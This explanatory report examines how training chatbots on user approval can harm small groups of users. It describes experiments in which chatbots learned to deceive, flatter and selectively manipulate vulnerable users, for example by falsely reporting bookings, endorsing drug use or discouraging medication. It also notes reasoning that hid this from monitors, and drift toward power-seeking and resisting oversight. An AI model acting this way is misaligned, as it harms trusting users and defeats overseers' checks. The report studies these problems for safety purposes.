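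The evidence is too weak to establish Jin and Egami's conclusion that treating everyone violates the 2.5% limit. The 3.9% is an estimate of the most harm the data allow, so the true rate could be below 2.5%, and the estimate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Compared with treating everyone, the first conformal rule would rule out at most about ten cases of harm, but about 13 fewer of the 667 people would have a good outcome. These differences are small enough to be partly noise.

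The cutoff also determines what counts as harm. If a person would have scored 60 after a neutral conversation but scored 95 after the AI's arguments, they count as unharmed because both scores are above 50.

### A count of people harmed is still an average

This guarantee is stricter than a limit on the average effect, because one person's benefit cannot cancel another's harm. But it is still an aggregate guarantee, so the people harmed could all belong to a group for whom harm is certain. Jin and Egami note that giving the intervention to a random 2.5% of people would satisfy the limit trivially. This is true even if the intervention harms everyone who receives it.

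They suggest protecting chosen subgroups by comparing each new person only with past participants from the same subgroup. This has the same limits as the doctor's list, and a subgroup of one person would have no past participants to compare that person with.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the idea to sequences of decisions. In its opening example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication would in half of the cases. Using surgery only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 but halves the harm rate.

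Li and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward for each action, equal to a weight β times the estimated harm rate among people in the same state. To estimate that rate, they must assume how strongly a person's outcomes under the two actions are correlated. They cannot learn this correlation from the data, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Suppose surgery is better by one point on average, and outcomes under each treatment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two. The formula they use then gives a harm rate of 36% if the outcomes are uncorrelated, 13% if the correlation is 0.9, and zero if it is perfect.

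The method was tested on data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. A policy trained only for good outcomes scored 6.06, with an estimated harm rate of 26.8%. With β at 5, the penalised policies scored between 5.1 and 5.2, with harm rates between 8% and 11%, depending on the assumed correlation. The unpenalised policy has the same harm rate at all three correlations, although the formula for harm depends on the correlation. This suggests that the assumed correlation was varied during training but not when measuring harm, so the comparison probably understates the uncertainty. The penalty also counts harm against a policy without capping it, so a large enough benefit can still outweigh a high harm rate.

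### Differential privacy as a guarantee for each contributor

Differential privacy provides a worst-case bound for every person who contributes data. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, considers an algorithm K that adds randomness to its output. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and every set S of possible outputs,

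P(K(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(K(D′) ∈ S)

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the output about whether a particular person contributed. The bound also covers any consequence of the output. If an insurer has a 1% chance of refusing someone when their data are absent, then with ε = 1, including their data can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. A common variant adds a small probability δ to the bound.

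Google uses this variant to train the language models in Gboard, its phone keyboard, on what people type. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how the training limits each phone's influence:

1. A phone trains a copy of the model on its own text and calculates the resulting change in the weights.
2. If the change is longer than a limit C, the phone shrinks it to length C.
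3. The server combines the changes from at least 6,500 phones and adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 7C in the main runs.
4. A timer stops the phone from taking part again for a set period, typically a few days.

A single phone can move the sum by at most C in any direction, which the noise easily hides. If all 6,500 phones push in the same direction, they can move it by up to 6,500C, which the noise barely affects. The model can therefore learn what many people have in common while learning very little about any one of them.

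The strength of the guarantee varies by model. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports ε values between 0.994 and 13.69 for more than 30 Gboard models, with δ at 10⁻¹⁰. The strongest guarantee covered Brazilian Portuguese, where each round used over 12,000 phones and no phone took part more than twice in 2,000 rounds. An ε of 0.994 allows a probability to rise by a factor of 2.7, but 13.69 allows a factor of about 880,000, which is almost no formal protection. Xu and Zhang describe an ε of 10 as reasonable in practice and cite research suggesting that such models may be more private than the worst case implies. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model in production that Google trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee.

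People in small populations are harder to protect because the same phones have to take part more often. The 2023 model for Portugal drew on about 830,000 phones, each of which could take part up to eight times. The Brazilian model drew on 16.6 million phones, each of which could take part at most three times. By Xu and colleagues' measure, the privacy loss was about four times as high in Portugal as in Brazil. The guarantee is per device, so someone who types on two phones has less protection.

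Repeated training weakens the guarantee further because privacy losses accumulate. Under the simplest accounting, the ε values add up. At Composer's pace of 1,752 versions a year, an ε of 0.01 per version would total 17.5 for a person who contributed to every version that year. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but a developer still has to set a privacy budget for the whole period.

### Why this does not limit harm from the model's answers

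Differential privacy can cover every contributor because it is a property of the training algorithm. The developer decides how much one person's data can change the weights and how much noise to add, so the proof needs no assumptions about the contributors. But harm from an answer depends on the reader's circumstances and what they do next, which the developer does not control.

Differential privacy limits the harm that comes from a person's participation in a study, but not the harm from the study's conclusions. Dwork illustrates this with Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part. Similarly, a chatbot user who receives dangerous advice would almost certainly have received it even if the developer had left that user's conversations out of the training data.

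The guarantee does limit what one contributor can do to everyone else, so a single malicious user can do little to train a private model to give harmful answers. But the chatbot in Han and colleagues' experiment became less likely to refuse because of a pattern in many users' heart reactions, and differentially private training is designed to preserve such patterns.

It can even make rare harms harder to correct. If an update hurts one user in a million, that user's feedback may be the only sign of the problem in the training data, and the algorithm is designed to limit that feedback's effect. To act on what happened to that person, the developer would need a separate channel, such as a complaint that a staff member reads.

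## Training experiments in which a few users are harmed

A complaint channel only works if the harmed users complain. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known training experiment on this problem, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, and the users who received the most dangerous advice were the ones who liked it. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, a chatbot learned to recognise and mislead those users while treating everyone else well.

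### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that already had safety training. They created four kinds of conversation covering 28 topics, and another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations for them. In most of the conversations, a second copy of Llama played the user and rated the chatbot's responses from 1 to 10. Training then repeated these steps:

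1. The current chatbot talks to the simulated users.
2. The top sixteenth of conversations by rating count as a thumbs up, and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down.
3. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that works with this kind of feedback, makes responses like the first group more likely and responses like the second group less likely.
4. The updated chatbot starts the next round.

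At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval.

| Conversation | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do | Average rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants approval for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit | 4.3 → 8.6 |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking | 2.9 → 8.3 |
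| Advice | The user is unsure whether to do something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead | 8.4 → 9.5 |
| Politics | The user asks a leading political question | Agree, however extreme the view | 6.8 → 9.6 |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost all conversations, except some involving advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. One trained chatbot told a transplant patient that skipping a dose of anti-rejection medication would probably make little difference. Three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

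KTO can only reinforce random variations in what the chatbot already says, so the harmful behaviour must have developed from small differences between mostly acceptable responses.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Many people who ask a therapist for help want honesty more than approval, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Gameable users still rewarded approval of their harmful plans, while the others preferred compassionate responses that encouraged them to change.

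Each conversation began with a note representing the chatbot's memory of the user, including their age, job, problem and character traits. The notes portrayed gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The chatbot could learn which traits went with which ratings only from the feedback.

In one comparison, a restaurant owner named Mateo writes that he keeps losing his temper with his staff and his wife. When the note describes him as open to feedback, the trained chatbot praises his courage and offers to help him find the causes of his anger. When the note instead describes him as convinced that the chatbot is infallible, the chatbot tells him to yell at his staff more often and says his wife should be more submissive. Much of this harm would fall on people who have never used the chatbot, and a per-user guarantee would not cover them.

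The researchers' ratings for each group show why training favours this behaviour. The last column combines these ratings for a population in which 2% of users are gameable.

| Chatbot | Gameable users' rating | Other users' rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |

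A chatbot that encouraged everyone's harmful plans would get terrible ratings from the 98% of users who aren't gameable, but it can please both groups by encouraging only the gameable users' plans. Gameable users contributed only about 0.04 points of the 0.39-point rise in average satisfaction, so a developer who watched the average would see a modest improvement and no sign that the chatbot was encouraging some users' harmful plans.

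Gameable users were only 2% of all users, but they had a large influence because the training used only the highest and lowest ratings. They disliked the original chatbot's sensible advice, so if the researchers ranked all users' conversations together, this group could have supplied up to a third of the thumbs-down examples.

Average reward and harm to a minority therefore rose together. Average harm also rose, unlike in the choice between policies A and B. The original chatbot gave almost no harmful advice in these conversations. If the trained chatbot misled nearly every gameable user, the overall rate of harm rose from near zero to about 2%. An aggregate limit of 1% would have ruled out the update, if the developer measured harm rather than approval. The same limit would allow such an update if only one user in a thousand were gameable.

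### How the chatbot recognised vulnerable users

Williams and colleagues also tried subtler signals than a note calling the user gullible, this time with half of the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may have made the chatbot more careful at first.

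In other versions, the chatbot had no memory. When the two groups' opening messages differed only slightly, it struggled to tell them apart from one message but did better after a second. When the openings were identical, it could use only the rest of the conversation. In these harder versions, about 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of conversations with the others. Removing the chatbot's memory therefore did not protect vulnerable users, and its mistakes in telling users apart exposed other people to the same advice. The researchers expect these rates to depend on how common gameable users are, since a chatbot that is unsure about someone does better to assume they belong to the larger group.

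### Standard tests and the missing context

Williams and colleagues ran three standard tests on the trained chatbots, with higher scores being worse on each. The first measures sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, by checking how much a user's hints change the chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions. The second measures how much the chatbot's praise for a poem, argument or solution depends on what the user says about it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic.

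| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in praise | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original on all three tests. None of the test questions included a gameable user's memory, so nothing in them would prompt the chatbot to behave differently. Adding such a memory to each question might reveal the problem, but the tester would have to know which traits to include, and few would think to include a fondness for red.

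The researchers recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer can do. Even in those conversations, a language model used as a judge recognised open encouragement of harmful habits much more reliably than subtle steering in the booking and advice conversations.

### Safety data and vetoes

Mixing safety examples into every round of training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. The added examples did improve the test scores, as the table shows. A developer relying on those tests would have become more confident in a chatbot that was still encouraging people's addictions.

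The other remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations before training and removed the harmful ones. The researchers tried a general instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that used vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem in every setting.

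In the therapy and politics conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. This is probably because users consistently preferred the slightly worse of two acceptable responses, and training amplified that preference. In the booking and advice conversations, the judge often failed to detect the harm.

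The booking chatbot also learned a different behaviour when trained with a veto. Instead of falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, which users would eventually discover, it discouraged people from booking. When one user wanted a pass for a film festival, the chatbot warned that reading subtitles for several films would be tiring and suggested starting with something shorter. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares fixing such behaviour to whack-a-mole, because the incentive to manipulate users remains after each fix and the next form of manipulation may be harder to detect.

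Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not reliably expose the problem either. When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. For a man addicted to methamphetamine, it wrote that another dose would help him keep his job. A monitor that looked for stated bad intentions would therefore usually have missed the harmful advice.

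### Are the simulated users realistic?

Several features of the experiment made harmful behaviour easier to learn than it would be in a real service. The booking tool consistently failed, and users who followed harmful advice consistently had a good experience straight afterwards. Gameable users also rewarded approval more regularly than all but a few real people would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does.

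The main defence of these experiments is the 2% result, because it makes them relevant even if only a small minority of real users resemble the gameable ones. Some people like having their views confirmed, and many rate a response before its consequences are clear, so they can't penalise errors they can't yet see.

This is a good argument that the danger is real, but the minority must also give enough feedback, be fairly consistent and be recognisable to the model. At the rate of hearts in the live test by Han and colleagues, a million users who each receive 100 messages would give about 100,000 hearts. About 2,000 of those would come from the gameable 2% if they react as often as everyone else. That could be enough to learn from, but neither experiment tested this.

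Production systems may also have safeguards, such as the separate safety reward that Han and colleagues used. In Williams and colleagues' main runs, the simulated users' approval was the only reward. Current models are far more capable than Llama-3-8B, which could make them better at resisting harmful incentives or better at exploiting them. An experiment with real users would help settle this, but deliberately training a chatbot to mislead people with addictions would be unethical. The closest human evidence that Williams and colleagues cite is a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on people's evaluations taught models to mislead the evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were not users with a personal problem, and a model usually has no exploitable information about an individual evaluator.

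### Later evidence on feedback and personalization

The experiment assumes that some people reward responses that wrongly agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this in three datasets of human choices between chatbot responses. In all three, people preferred the more validating response more often than the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers judged the responses, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study diverse values.

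Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and fell to −2.3 in Community Alignment. Real feedback can therefore contain the signal that Williams and colleagues simulated, although its strength depends heavily on who gives the feedback and how. Even with a difference near zero, 2% of people could be rewarding bad advice every time.

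Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested how personal information affects 14 finished models. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and measured how often each model agreed when it should have objected. Putting a matching user profile directly before the message raised this rate by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from personal conversation in general, not from tailoring to a particular person. The experiment shows that memory can make existing models more compliant. The researchers did not train the models on user feedback, so the results do not show that learning from deployment caused this.

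Replacing users with an AI judge does not by itself avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained with judges that emphasised these values showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the others. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found a larger effect from training for warmth, which raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user also stated a belief about the answer. People with mistaken beliefs may therefore be harmed more by a change that many users would find pleasant.

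Recent models can also exploit a person's vulnerability without further training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as a company's customer assistant. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then added a hidden instruction to promote the other one. One airline customer, for example, had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Some customers mentioned a difficulty, such as being short of money, while others stated the opposite in otherwise identical messages.

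Fourteen of the models promoted the company's option, and twelve used customers' distress or lack of money to do so. Among the nine open models, the instruction increased this kind of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money problems than for those without. The extra increase for anxious customers was 6.7 points. But customers who said they knew little about the subject faced slightly less exploitation than those who claimed to understand it.

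One model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies, so a current model can largely resist such instructions, though it may not resist retraining on user approval. Jiang and colleagues also found that language models without special training were poor at telling exploitation from ordinary sales talk. They averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, while detectors trained for the task reached 79%. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training, which is a serious weakness in a veto meant to protect unusual users.

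Users can also harm others through their feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a little malicious feedback from users with no special access could make a model give incorrect information to everyone.

### Safety drift from repeated updates

An update can make a model less safe even if nobody rewards harmful behaviour. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained safe models on ordinary instructions and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. After training on 3,000 randomly chosen examples, the success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for one model and from 3.2% to 9.8% for another. A third model reached 16.6% after standard training on a sequence of four tasks.

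The examples that would change the model's weights most did the most damage. Many of them required a very short answer from a model that had learned to give long ones. When Bach and colleagues trained the third model only on examples with a moderate effect, the success rate after the four tasks was 6%. Using the examples with the smallest effect lowered it to 3% but also reduced average task performance from 58.1% to 56.3%.

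This remedy could disadvantage unusual users. Examples that call for large changes may include requests the current model handles badly, so filtering them out could slow improvement for the people it serves worst. Worst-group training does the opposite by giving high losses more weight. Bach and colleagues did not measure how their method affected different groups of users.

Repeated updates also make small losses hard to notice. Suppose harmful requests succeed 0.01 percentage points more often with each version. Almost no test would detect a change that small, but at Composer's pace of 1,752 versions a year, the changes would add up to 17.5 points. A developer therefore needs to compare each new version with a fixed early version as well as the previous one.

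An overall score can also hide changes in particular behaviours. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small models on different mixtures of correct and subtly harmful medical advice. In a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not move, although the models had clearly changed in whether they sought extra resources or power and whether they accepted human oversight. If seven scores count equally, a seven-point change in one moves the average by only one point. Kaplan had selected those two behaviours because of their preliminary results, so the next test used new questions, and it again found a clear shift towards self-interest. Harmful advice caused far more drift than correct advice.

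To separate real drift from chance, Kaplan compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. The method could then reliably detect changes of a few percentage points. It compares kinds of behaviour, not users, so it would miss a change that affected only people with a particular memory or history.

One of the two models could reason before answering, and its reasoning hid the drift. Even when three-quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning turned off, the same weights produced steadily worse answers as the harmful share increased. Companies sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. If a service did this only for users on its cheapest plan, an update could pass every test in the default setting and still give those users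 worse answers.

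## What records from deployed chatbots show

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it because the new version had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Part of its training reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on real users' approval had apparently pushed a deployed chatbot in the same direction as training on simulated approval did in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

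### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o combined training changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no results for a model trained without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change that signal caused.

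The update passed through OpenAI's usual checks before release.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model feels to use | Some testers found it slightly off |
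| A/B test | A small number of users' ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

No test measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the expert testers did not name it and some were more concerned about tone and style. The update had good scores, but a few experienced people had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI released it and later called that decision "the wrong call".

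The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI's metrics for these tests include thumbs ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve, so a model that wins approval by flattery will tend to do well in both training and the A/B test. The metrics are also aggregates, like Cursor's A/B figures, and can hide harm to a few users.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about another day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The correction was fast by most standards because the change was visible in ordinary conversations. A chatbot that flattered only 2% of its users might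 have stayed in service much longer.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes. Letting qualitative warnings outweigh a good average is an improvement for users whose problems don't show up in that average. But testers can only object to behaviour they encounter, and people who volunteer for an early trial may be very different from someone in a crisis.

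OpenAI acknowledges that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. It does not estimate how many people came to harm.

### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. Windows Central reported in *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* that it knew of no earlier release of such data by an AI company of this size. The shares below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column multiplies them by the 800 million weekly users that the company's chief executive claimed that month.

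| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the counts would not give the total number of people. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

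The same estimate can sound reassuring as a percentage, since 99.85% of users show no explicit sign of suicidal planning in a given week, or alarming as a count, since 1.2 million people do. The count also grows with the service. If the share had been the same in April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, the count would have been 750,000. It would then have risen by 60% in six months without any change in an individual user's chance of being in that group. If an aggregate guarantee limits only the rate, a developer can meet it every year while the number of people affected keeps rising.

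Neither number is a harm rate in Kallus's sense, because neither measures harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been in distress without it, and some may have turned to it because they were in distress. A helpful answer could have protected some of them.

The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. OpenAI notes that for a condition affecting one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag 630 people correctly and 999 by mistake, so the estimated share would be 0.16% instead of 0.07%. OpenAI does not say whether it corrected its estimates for such errors. The estimates would also miss people who hide their distress from the chatbot. The company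 warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

A weekly share also leaves the yearly share uncertain. If the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share is still 0.15%. If they are different people every week, it is 7.8%. Anyone designing a per-user guarantee that covers a year would need to know which case is closer to the truth, because the first calls for close attention to a small group and the second for protecting a much larger one.

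The chatbot's responses to these people are more direct evidence about harm. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default model, made unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm 65% less common in real use. But it does not give the rate before or after the update. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people got one relevant response a week, 42,000 of them would get an unsatisfactory one each week at a rate of 3.5%, and 4,200 at 0.35%.

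The updated model also behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5 model. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% should not be applied to the 1.2 million people. The standard for a good answer is also not fully settled, since clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases.

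### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers were at Anthropic. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or their value judgments or actions do not reflect their own values. Since a transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

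A small model first removed conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from none to severe on three kinds of potential:

- Reality distortion, which is severe if the chatbot confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact.
- Value judgment distortion, which is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot.
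- Action distortion, which is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of these, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe rate for each of the other two was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 came from a severely vulnerable user, for example someone in an acute crisis.

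In some conversations, there were signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users had done something that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message the chatbot wrote, which they immediately regretted. These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following the chatbot's advice may not return to say so.

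Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of severe meets it even if the human chose moderate. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have reached the second stage. The researchers therefore do not present their rates as precise.

The risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did around 5% of those about health. For software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. Anthropic's overall rate would therefore fall if more programmers signed up, even if the risk to people asking about relationships stayed the same.

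The biggest gap for this report is that the researchers examined each conversation separately and did not follow users. Suppose everyone has 1,000 conversations a year. If every conversation has the same 0.076% chance of being severe, each user has about a 53% chance of at least one severe conversation that year. If the severe conversations all fall on one user in 1,000, those users have a severe problem in 76% of their conversations and everyone else has none. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a per-user guarantee holds.

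### Whether users approve of these conversations

Anthropic keeps user-rated conversations longer than others, so Sharma and colleagues were able to study more than 500,000 of them from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted against their own values, presumably because the researchers partly relied on signs of regret to identify those cases.

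This is probably the best evidence from a deployed system that users can approve of conversations that harm them. Users who regret what happened can warn the developer with a thumbs down, but those who still believe the falsehood thank the chatbot for it. The evidence is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

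Whether a developer's training rewards such behaviour depends on the rest of the reward. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and generated 32 responses to each. They then used a preference model, which scores responses during training, to select the best one. This model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, and the responses it selected were disempowering about as often as those picked at random. It therefore neither encouraged the behaviour, as raw thumbs data might, nor discouraged it. This fits OpenAI's explanation of the April update, in which adding thumbs data to a reward weakened the part that had limited sycophancy.

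Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations during the year, particularly after May 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any one cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot. As models improve, people may also report fewer simple errors, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those rated. A developer who watches only rated conversations could mistake a change in who gives feedback for a change in the model.

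### Lawsuits over individual deaths

Lawsuits provide details of individual cases that rates leave out. Like a medical case report, a lawsuit can reveal a danger that nobody was looking for, but it cannot show how common the danger is and seldom proves the cause.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations had become but let them continue because the company put engagement ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). They also say that OpenAI could have blocked such conversations with technology it already used for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

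OpenAI denies responsibility for a teenage boy's suicide, arguing that his misuse of ChatGPT was to blame (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The family's lawyer replied that the boy had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*). After the family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers who may be in distress.

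Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to a second report in Fortune (2025). OpenAI's account of the April update shows that the company once released a sycophantic update over testers' doubts, but that version was in service for less than a week, almost a year after GPT-4o first appeared in ChatGPT. The account does not establish whether OpenAI did the same at the original launch, which is for the courts to decide.

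According to a motion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of eight early cases concerned deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Protections limited to minors would not have covered three of these five people.

The alleged victims may also include people who weren't users. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a man's estate to sue OpenAI separately from a state case over his mother's death. According to the Daily Journal, the judge reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks a company knew about, and that these may differ for self-harm and harm to others. A per-user guarantee would have protected the mother only if she used ChatGPT herself.

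The litigation has since grown. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court approved a team of lawyers to lead the coordinated cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints from two days in October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns.

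One of the October complaints concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED that conversations with ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and no verdict or ruling on liability had been reported. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability. The deaths and the company's later safety changes are documented, but OpenAI's responsibility for the deaths is still an allegation.

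Chat logs may show what ChatGPT wrote to these people, but they cannot directly show what would have happened if it had written something else. A count of lawsuits cannot show that for the population either. Thirty-three suits among 800 million weekly users is one for every 24 million, which is reassuring only if nearly everyone harmed goes to court. A family has to find the conversations, suspect a connection and get a lawyer, and people harmed less severely have little reason to sue.

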